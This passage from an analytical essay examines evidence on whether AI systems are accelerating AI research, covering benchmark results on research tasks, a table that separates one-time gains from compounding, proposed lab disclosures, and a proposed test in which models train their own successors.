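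The quality of a model's final result, regardless of how long it took, shows no such acceleration. It has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period. Newer models reach an expert's level much sooner, but their lead at the end is growing no faster than before. Both speed and final quality matter for self-improvement. If computing power is the bottleneck, needing half as much is like having twice as many chips, but a machine passes its final result on to its successor, so the quality of that result matters too.

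The models also seldom did anything very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the submissions. Most followed known recipes or combined known parts, some changed a part, and none invented a new one. The experts, who also had 40 hours of chip time, didn't invent anything either. A better reason for caution is that the experts were more careful about luck. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. An automated researcher that rarely repeats runs would build on some improvements that aren't real.

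The tasks also differ from most research in that each has a quick and accurate score. On versions of four tasks that withheld the scoring rule, Claude Opus 5.0's figure fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

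### Telling compounding from a one-time gain

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, and this year they gained 20. At least three different things could be happening:

| Year | One-time gain | Lasting speedup | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 80 |

The first year looks the same in every column, and METR's data cover about a year since the trend changed. The unreleased models make the first column less likely, but separating the second from the third will take longer. Unreleased models will remain important for this, since a company can release two models close together that it finished months apart.

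Even a clear rise in the third column might only mean that the company hired more people or bought more chips, so a test for compounding has to record those inputs or hold them constant. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate computing power, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its actions. Figures on computing power would help settle Tadepalli's objection. The share of research that AI performs is less useful here, because AI could do 99% of the work and progress could still slow if the remaining ideas were hard enough to find.

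METR reports that Anthropic's redactions covered forecasts of how future models would score. Releasing such forecasts after a delay would also let outsiders check whether progress had kept up with a prediction of compounding or had fallen back to the old rate.

The most direct test would be to measure *r*. Researchers could give a model the code that trains networks like it, a fixed amount of computing power and a deadline, and have it produce a better successor without help. Each successor would then do the same with the same resources. An unchanged copy of the first model would also work on each new version of the code, much as the original agent made every change in one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment. If the successors found larger improvements than the copy did, the improver would be getting better. If their improvements also stayed as large from one generation to the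 next, measured on tasks kept out of the search, the improver would be getting better fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. With a large model, each generation could take months and cost many millions of dollars, so the first versions of this test will probably use small networks.
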